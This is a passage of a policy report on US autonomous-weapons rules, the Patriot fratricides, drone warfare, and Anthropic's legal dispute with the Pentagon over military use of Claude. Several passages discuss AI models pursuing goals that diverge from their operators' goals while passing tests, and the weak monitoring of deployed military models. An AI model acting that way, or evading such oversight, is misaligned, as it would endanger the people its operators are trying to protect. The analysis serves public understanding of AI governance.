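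Systems that are not weapons also fall outside the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise the department could review a missile carefully and pay less attention to the program that chose its target. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also finds the definitions out of date but favours a smaller change.

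### Two senior reviews

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military puts them into operational use.

| | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
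| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Controls, training and doctrine have worked in demonstrations |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have covered realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards and monitoring are in place |
| Correction | The weapon stops or asks an operator if it cannot stay within its limits | Engineers can reprogram it quickly after unintended behaviour |
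| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed their review |

An approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Autonomous weapons are also exempt if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects under an operator's supervision, or if they use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

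Exempt weapons still have to be tested. Engineers must check the hardware and software, try the weapon against opponents who adapt to it, look for unexpected behaviour and test again after changes. The directive calls for reducing failures to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, and specifies that this does not mean minimising risk by never firing. One under secretary oversees work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but the directive sets no numerical pass mark comparable to the one-in-a-billion limit for airliners.

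In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews. The four officials who may request a waiver are the same four who carry out the reviews. The directive does not define urgent need or specify when a waiver expires. The waiver clause does not cover the separate rules on testing and legal review.

People judged the 2023 version of the directive by what they wanted it to do. According to Breaking Defense (2023), experts thought that its flowchart and new working group had turned a vague process into one that officials could follow. Breaking Defense also reported that Horowitz called it "not a major policy change" and pointed out that it didn't prohibit any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected to this and judged the directive an inadequate response to the risks.

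It is hard to tell from the public record who was right. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. In January 2023 a defence official declined to say whether any had. The exemptions may have covered everything the military wanted, or programme managers may have designed weapons to avoid the review. A law passed in 2024 requires the department to report approvals and waivers to Congress each year, which should at least let lawmakers see how often officials use the process.

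### The Patriot batteries of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system shows how people can supervise an automated weapon and still fail to prevent a mistake. Its radar tracks objects, and its software classifies them and recommends targets. An operator must approve each launch in one mode, while in another the system fires unless an operator stops it.

On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as a missile that homes in on radar. The signal that should have identified the jet as friendly was not working. The battery had no direct link to its headquarters, so its crew couldn't easily check with anyone who had a wider view. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. A British inquiry found that the crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust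 the system, and that the software would probably have reclassified the jet if they had waited.

Within days, another Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot attacked the radar in response. On April 2 a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. After the loss of the Tornado, crews had kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. When a display showed what looked like an incoming missile, an officer ordered the launchers made ready. She did not mean to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched at once. Scharre describes these events in *Army of None*.

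The unit that hit the Tornado had a human in the loop, while the unit that hit the F/A-18 had humans on the loop. Neither arrangement worked, because the operators had little information beyond what the system showed them. By contrast, in the nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers checked other sensors before acting.

A Defense Science Board task force later counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine Iraqi missile attacks in the main phase of the war. Two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 flights is an error rate of roughly one in 20,000. But if we count the nine missiles and the two aircraft as the system's targets, about 18% were friendly. Even rare mistakes make up a large share of the system's attacks when friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles. A test against a few missiles in an otherwise empty sky would not have revealed this problem.

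Several parts of Directive 3000.09 address such failures. The controls must show operators what the system is doing and how to switch functions off, and training must cover the system's limits. Yet a Patriot battery defending a base against missiles would probably not need the senior reviews, because it fits the exemption for supervised defence against sudden attack. The exemption makes sense because a person may react too slowly to stop a missile, but that person may also be too slow to stop the system from making a mistake.

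### What autonomy adds on the battlefield

Most of the evidence for the advantages of autonomy comes from the war in Ukraine. Drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). The newspaper gives no source for the estimate. The estimate also covers all drones, and people fly most of them by radio, so it is better evidence for the advantages of cheap drones than for those of autonomy.

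The radio link is the main weakness of these drones. Jamming can cut it, and so can hills or buildings when a drone descends towards its target. Some newer drones let the operator mark a target on the video from a distance. Software then follows the target and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, even if the link fails.

The published hit rates suggest a large improvement:

- Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, reported in February 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets.
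- Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported the following month that autonomous guidance raised the success rate from between 10% and 20% to about 70% or 80%.
- Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology programme, told Reuters in 2024 that most units hit 30% to 50% of their targets and new pilots as few as 10%. He predicted about 80% for drones with AI.

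An attacker needs about seven drones for each hit on average if 15% of them hit, and fewer than two if 75% do. The difference matters to an army that is short of trained pilots as well as drones.

None of these figures comes from a controlled trial with the same pilots, targets and jamming. Makarchuk's 80% was a forecast from an official whose programme promoted the technology, and Bondar relied heavily on people involved in developing and using it. Units may have used the better drones for easier or harder attacks, which would skew the comparison. The improvement is probably real, since a drone that keeps steering after losing its link has an obvious advantage, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

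The figures also concern drones whose targets a person has chosen. Under the American definitions these are semi-autonomous weapons, which don't need a senior review. The figures therefore provide little evidence about weapons that choose targets themselves, and a hit rate doesn't measure how often a weapon attacks when it shouldn't. Both armies also avoid jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that trail a thin optical fibre to carry the operator's commands instead of radio.

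Autonomy could still offer advantages that a cable cannot, because one person cannot steer 100 drones at once or react to an attack in a second. AI already speeds up the planning of attacks. NOTUS reported that Anthropic's Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

Early in the war the United States also struck a girls' school in the city of Minab, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military site. The strike killed an estimated 120 children. There is no public evidence that AI chose the school, but people who process targets so quickly have less time to notice old data. Some targeting experts want more automation for this reason. For example, software could compare each proposed target with public maps and refer any mismatch to a person.

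### The January strategy and "imperfect alignment"

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made speed the department's priority in an AI strategy memorandum dated January 9, 2026. He told officials to accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

The memorandum does not define "alignment." AI researchers use the word for the match between a system's aims and its operators' intentions. If Hegseth meant this, he accepted some risk of systems with competing goals in return for speed. He may instead have meant that officials should act before every office agrees. This second meaning fits the text slightly better, because the sentence comes in a passage about how quickly the department learns and adopts new tools, and the memorandum uses the word in a bureaucratic sense elsewhere, as when Hegseth wants existing AI policies to align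 with his directions. But a reader in charge of AI weapons could easily take the word in the researchers' sense.

Hegseth did not estimate either risk. His claim could be true of software that drafts reports and false of a weapon that selects targets, but the memorandum applies it to both. He also described military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future. If the race has no finish, a three-month delay loses about three months' advantage. That loss may be decisive in wartime, but it is a weaker reason to hurry than the possibility of a rival winning permanently.

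The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials should remove. It created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a law. Directive 3000.09 is one such requirement, but it allows only the deputy secretary to waive its senior reviews. The strategy leaves unclear which rule prevails. The under secretary for research and engineering, who runs the board, is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development.

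Hegseth also wanted the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. For office systems this mainly means frequent updates, but replacing the model in an autonomous weapon could change the algorithms enough to require both senior reviews again. Officials would then have to complete the reviews very quickly, decide the change was not substantial, or miss the deadline.

The same document called for contracts that permit "any lawful use" of a company's AI, a demand at the centre of the department's dispute with Anthropic.

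### A new targeting doctrine and an overdue directive

In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets but did not publish it. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV carried its report in June as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter describes an expected move from systems in which a person starts each action (a human in the loop) to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (a human on the loop). The chapter adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

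The chapter is about the future and does not authorise any particular weapon. The doctrine warns commanders against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps them responsible for obeying the law of war. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This could accurately describe current practice even if the doctrine provides for something else. But nobody has explained which decisions count as "critical", which leaves room for disagreement.

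The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, required the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. By early December there was no public sign of a new version. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the revision without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The memorandum also provided for a classified annex, so some of the new rules may never become public.

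The memorandum calls for speed but contains more specific safety duties than the January strategy. National security agencies must ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability means that people can monitor and correct a system. Steerability means "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to the technical meaning of alignment. Officials had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing military AI.

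Another duty could conflict with these. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or change an AI system the armed forces depend on unless the government approves. A commander can't rely on a weapon that its supplier might switch off during a battle. But a developer that found its model pursuing a competing goal could no longer stop every copy by itself, the way OpenAI stopped its research model in July. The military would need its own way to detect the problem and shut the model down.

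The memorandum's critics doubted that its safeguards would matter. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) read it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to adoption. EPIC, a privacy group, charged in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it supported civil liberties only in words. Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked Hegseth how the department would stop an enemy from manipulating autonomous weapons into attacking friendly troops or civilians. Gallego told NOTUS about a week later that he had received no reply.

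Horowitz, who had left the Pentagon by then, was less worried about the revision. He expected the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons, since a commander has little use for one that behaves unpredictably. He thought Congress should require by law that humans make decisions about the use of force.

A review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, offers some evidence of how the department follows its existing guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Six of the 10 officials had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether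 anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

Ten projects are too few to represent 300, some were at an early stage, and the principles are guidance rather than binding rules. The staffing figures are stronger evidence of a problem. The division that helps teach these principles was authorized to hire 10 people but employed three in February, and the GAO reported that the department was unlikely to fill the other posts. The June memorandum adds safety duties, but the department would need more people to carry them out.

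### What Congress proposed

A U.S. Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, a first step towards the law that Horowitz wanted (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). One provision, by Senator Mark Kelly, would keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). According to NOTUS, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment." It would also require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress.

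The bill uses the directive's phrase and, like the directive, doesn't define it. A law would still be harder to waive than an internal rule. The Barrier Removal Board, for example, could not waive it. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned that any policy on this technology could be out of date within six months, a concern that favours general wording over detailed limits.

In September, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that their department had put adoption of AI ahead of governance and that this might have led to faulty operations (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*). An incident-reporting law would help show whether the lawmakers were right.

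### Counter-drone weapons and the cost of delay

On September 28, Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approval of weapons that stop drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* explains that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and that lawyers should finish most weapon reviews within 10 days. Under the memo, when tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials should grant temporary or conditional approval while the paperwork continues.

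Officials who ignore the harm caused by delay will take too long to approve a system. If hostile drones attack a base every week, a month's delay can lead to deaths. Temporary approval also has the advantage that officials can withdraw it if the system performs badly. One military service has little reason to repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use.

The incentives are less balanced than the principle. An official who refuses a request must send a written explanation to a central task force. If an official doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. These rules make a wrongful refusal easy to trace, so an official who is unsure may find it safer to approve.

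The Patriot figures suggest where such approvals could go wrong. The memorandum covers the defence of bases in the United States, where nearly everything in the sky is harmless. If a base's sensors pick up 10,000 harmless objects for every hostile drone, and the system mistakes one in 10,000 of those harmless objects for a threat, about half its alerts will be false. A mistake would do little damage if the system jammed a hobbyist's drone, but could kill people if it fired at a small aircraft.

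In an announcement reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the department states that the memorandum does not change the rules on when forces may use these weapons or permit compromises on safety. The department issued a corrected copy in November, according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026).

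### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Two days after signing the counter-drone memorandum, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and supply drones and robots for all the services. The armed forces have 11 combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a type of task, and last added one in 2019. A planning team called Project Agincourt is supposed to have the new command partly operational by October 1, 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the team's November 30 memorandum set a January 7 deadline for proposing a commander to the president.

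The command does not exist yet. According to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, Trump can create it under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and Congress may have to pass a law to give it the buying powers Hegseth wants. If Congress does not act, the planning memorandum suggests that the secretary delegate powers he already has.

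A single command could make approval safer, because people who learned from a weapon's failure in one service could correct the same weapon in another. It could also concentrate conflicts of interest. The Senate's defence bill proposes a similar command with authority over operational testing, so an organisation meant to field autonomous weapons quickly would also help judge whether they were ready. NIH had the same conflict when it both funded virus research and decided which projects needed extra review.

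### China, Russia and the UN talks

American officials justify moving quickly partly by pointing to what China and Russia might do. International rules could weaken that argument if all three countries accepted them. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic lists the United States, China and Russia among the countries that have resisted calls to negotiate a binding agreement while investing in the technology.

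China's position is the hardest to classify because it has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but defines them very narrowly. Under its definition, a weapon must operate without any human control throughout its mission, be impossible to switch off, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. Few commanders would want such a weapon, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. China could therefore accept the ban it supports and continue to build drones that choose their targets.

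Russia says existing law is enough and opposes a new treaty. In December 2023 it voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed by 152 votes to four. China abstained. The United States supported that resolution but voted with Russia against a similar one in November 2025. It had preferred a voluntary declaration on military AI, which dozens of countries endorsed but China and Russia did not.

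UN Secretary-General António Guterres called lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" and wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Experts negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons worked on a draft that would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and regulate the rest, for example by limiting their targets and the time and area in which they operate. The United States already asks for similar limits in Directive 3000.09, so the draft would require less change from the Pentagon than a complete ban would.

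The experts had to report to a review conference of the convention in November 2026. The convention's members decide by consensus, so Russia or any other member can prevent them from opening treaty negotiations. Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate outside the convention, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. This would avoid the veto, but the countries with the most advanced weapons could stay out, as the United States, China and Russia have done with the landmine treaty.

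## Anthropic and the Pentagon: who sets the limits on military use

With no treaty on autonomous weapons in force, Anthropic tried in early 2026 to set two contractual limits on the Pentagon's use of its AI. The Pentagon rejected the limits, declared the company a supply chain risk and moved the work to competitors.

### What Claude already did for the military

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the relationship in detail. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through partner companies. The Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth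 up to $200 million.

The department's partners had to accept a usage policy that was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department raised no security concern about these limits until the 2026 dispute.

American forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to an Al Jazeera report cited in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

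### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let it and its contractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Hegseth's January strategy then required such a clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, described as follows:

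- **Mass domestic surveillance.** Anthropic supported lawful foreign intelligence work but not the use of AI to watch Americans on a large scale.
- **Fully autonomous weapons.** These take people out of the loop entirely and automate both the choice of targets and the attack.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply the government. Amodei refused the demand and said publicly that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

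Just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal letter that followed was much narrower. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts.

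The order also affected agencies that had no part in the argument about weapons. Within days the Treasury, the health department and the Department of Veterans Affairs had stopped or suspended their use of Claude. Yet the negotiations continued. On March 2 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, signed a memorandum calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Two days later he emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the draft contract.

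### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth compared Anthropic's position to Boeing telling the military whom to shoot at. Voters choose a president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts decide what is lawful. If a supplier can forbid a lawful operation, an unelected executive shares the president's command. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, made the same argument in April, writing that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported. The problem also grows with the number of suppliers, because a commander whose operation relied on ten programs might have to check ten lists of forbidden uses.

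The department also had practical worries. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations, but an exception that requires a phone call would be useless in an emergency, such as when a crew has a minute to stop a missile.

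Finally, the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's two exclusions would barely have restricted the department, and the quarrel was mainly about who had the authority to impose them. But a spokesman's assurance doesn't bind a later administration, and Directive 3000.09 already allows weapons that choose their own targets if they pass review.

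The Boeing comparison fits Anthropic's limit on weapons better than its limit on surveillance. Boeing tells the air force how much load a wing can bear, though it doesn't choose targets. The weapons limit is similar because it concerns what the product can safely do. But a pilot can exceed a load limit in an emergency and accept the danger, whereas the military could not have made that choice under Anthropic's contract. The surveillance limit rests mainly on a view of what a government should do to its citizens, which is much closer to the decisions Hegseth wanted to keep.

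### Anthropic's case

Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he thought fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical for national defence. But he objected that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to run them. Anthropic had trained and tested Claude, so it knew more than the department about how the model fails. He had offered to work with the department to make such systems more reliable, but said the department had not accepted.

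This is a claim about malfunction, such as a weapon mistaking a school bus for a troop carrier. Engineers can measure and reduce how often that happens. In his statement, Amodei gives no error rate at which he would drop the objection, but in principle there could be one.

A model that pursued a goal in conflict with its trainers' goals might still recognise targets very accurately and pass every reliability test. Anthropic's stated reason for the exclusion would then no longer apply, but the danger would remain, so a different objection would be needed. The court's order mentions that language models can act in ways that diverge from their trainers' goals, and that the risk is higher with little supervision. Neither side relied on this danger in the dispute over weapons.

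The Pentagon came closer than Anthropic did to raising the risk that a model might turn against its operators. In his memorandum, Michael warned that the department might have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", with hidden biases that could emerge during a battle. He feared aims that a supplier had deliberately built in, rather than aims that had emerged by accident in training. In either case, the department would need a way to discover before deployment whether a model will turn against its operators in a situation the tests did not include.

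The dispute also complicates the idea of alignment, because the developer and the operator wanted different things from the model. A version of Claude that refused to run an unsupervised weapon would have been aligned with Anthropic but not with the Pentagon.

Anthropic argued that surveillance law is out of date. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. An AI system could combine millions of these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and "any lawful use" would permit it. Parnell's remark that mass surveillance is illegal doesn't address this, because the two sides may mean different things by surveillance. A better reply is that Congress should close this gap in the law, though a company that waits for Congress may be helping the government exploit the gap in the meantime.

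### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so the company had to sue twice. A California judge, Rita Lin, suspended the government's measures in one case on March 26. On April 8 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two courts also reached opposite results in their final rulings.

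| | California, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage a system | "Any person" who may do so, even without hostile intent |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Milder measures | The record showed no real consideration of them | The department had shown that none would do |
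| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's rights | A harmless error |
| Result | Anthropic won, and the broad ban is blocked | Anthropic lost 2–1, and the Pentagon can exclude it |

The courts disagreed less about the meaning of "risk" than the results suggest. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Washington majority did not dispute that Anthropic lacked the bad motive that the California law requires. The majority held that its own statute required no such motive. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought it did. The real conflict is over why the department acted, because both courts considered the same events.

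There was little evidence of danger. By the time of the rulings, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Washington majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates. It also cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but they had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to solve the problem.

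The majority also relied on an episode in which Anthropic allegedly said that a planned operation would break its terms. According to the California record, an unnamed executive had questioned a use of Claude while talking to a software supplier, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. Judge Lin noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The difference was that the department no longer trusted Anthropic.

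On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). No decision was public by early December.

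Until then, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, but other agencies can use it. On November 20, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those limits are much broader than the two Anthropic had insisted on keeping, according to the California order.

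### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI says its contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon accepted three limits from OpenAI after punishing Anthropic for insisting on two.

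The contract wording OpenAI published early in the year explains much of the difference. It permits all lawful uses and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department's Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so the clause may not prohibit anything the department currently allows. If the department relaxed the directive, the limit would relax too. A surveillance clause bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system to monitor Americans, which leaves open what happens to information collected by accident.

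In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to run AI from companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and SpaceX on its classified networks for lawful operational use. Most of the terms are not public. According to press reports in April, Google's agreement states that its AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The agreement reportedly also gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and requires it to help adjust its safety filters if the government asks. The directive also uses the word "appropriate", and the department decides what it means.

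These terms therefore differ from Anthropic's mainly in who interprets them. Anthropic wanted limits that would stay in place even if the law or the department's policy changed. The other published terms mostly restate the existing rules, so a company has grounds to complain if officials break those rules but not if officials rewrite them.

### What a developer can see or switch off

Even Anthropic's stricter terms depended on the department's honesty. The California order describes what happens once Claude Gov runs on a military system:

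1. The department and its cloud providers test the model and approve it. Anthropic doesn't conduct or supervise these tests.
2. The model stays fixed. Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down, and can change its behaviour only by supplying a new model, which the department must approve in turn.
3. Anthropic can't read the prompts. A monitor gives each one a risk score, but the company can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

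Anthropic could therefore neither detect nor stop a forbidden use. If an officer had connected Claude Gov to an autonomous weapon, the company would have had to learn of it from a contractor, an official or the press. Asking informal questions was one of the few checks it had left, and the department later cited one such question as evidence that Anthropic could not be trusted.

OpenAI said in February that it would keep its models in the cloud, run its own safety filters and involve employees with security clearances. These arrangements could reveal more than Anthropic's did if the employees can see how the military uses the model and report what they find. Amodei dismissed the safety layer as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memorandum, but he was a competitor who had just lost the work. Outsiders can't check whether he was right, because the networks are classified. Checking compliance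 falls mainly to the department's own lawyers and inspectors and to congressional committees. Trump's June memorandum requires a company to get government approval before it disables a military system, and this requirement could also limit what a filter may block.

Contract limits offer even less protection if the model has a competing goal, because a contract binds only the people who sign it. If Anthropic discovered such a goal in Claude Gov, it could only warn the department, whose officials had called the company hostile and might not believe it.

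### Refusing when others will sell

A developer that refuses a use prevents it only if every capable competitor also refuses. Suppose five companies could each supply a model for an autonomous weapon, and each has an independent 50% chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is about 3%. In practice, the companies' decisions are not independent, and the treatment of Anthropic probably made the others less willing to refuse.

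Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the maximum value of its two-year agreement, but the California injunction removed the broadest penalties. Investors seem to have given the risk little weight, since Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to Adevărul. A smaller developer without such backing might have given in by the deadline.

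Anthropic's refusal still made the terms of military AI contracts a public issue and forced competitors to state their own limits. It also kept Claude out of uses that Anthropic considered unsafe. But a less reliable model may have taken Claude's place, in which case the refusal would have increased the risk it was meant to reduce. Nobody outside the department can tell whether that happened, because no one has published a comparison of the models on military tasks.

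The government depended on Anthropic more than Hegseth's announcement implied. Claude was the first frontier model on its classified networks, and the military kept using it in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC. A March 5 memorandum gave the department's offices 180 days, until early September, to remove Anthropic's products. On September 11, officials still expected to need until October to move all classified work, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). This dependence gave Anthropic a few months of leverage, but the company promised not to use it and offered to keep Claude available until a replacement was ready.

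A supplier has more lasting power over future models. It can't switch off a model it has already delivered, but it can decline to provide the next one, and a year-old model is far behind its successors. The May agreements reduced this power by giving the Pentagon several suppliers, which did more for the Pentagon's independence than the designation did. Having several suppliers would also let commanders stop using a model that proved unsafe without losing AI altogether.

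The Washington ruling may make developers less willing to impose limits for safety reasons. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* observes that a law once associated with hostile suppliers can now apply to American companies whose restrictions conflict with the military's needs. If OpenAI learned that one of its models behaved dangerously when run unsupervised for several days and tried to forbid such use, the department could treat that restriction as a supply chain risk too, however good the evidence. OpenAI says it wants Congress to write safeguards for the highest-risk military uses. Such a law would protect a cautious supplier because the same limit would apply to its competitors.

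## Claude Mythos Preview: access for selected partners before general release

On April 7, 2026, while fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on military use, Anthropic announced its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, but withheld it from nearly all its customers. It gave access only to organisations that would use the model to repair software. Mythos Preview closely resembles the flaw-finding agent in the earlier examples, which a bank and an armed force both want.

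### What the model could do

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and its skill at hacking comes from its skill at programming. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the restricted release, describes thousands of serious flaws that were unknown to the software's developers. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance. Three that developers had already repaired give an idea of the range:

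- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.
- A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without noticing the problem.
- Several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, could together turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

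Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to exploit the flaws it found. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model could turn flaws into the components of an attack and then combine them into a complete one. A defender can usually repair a flaw without building the whole attack, so this ability helps attackers more than the ability to find flaws does.

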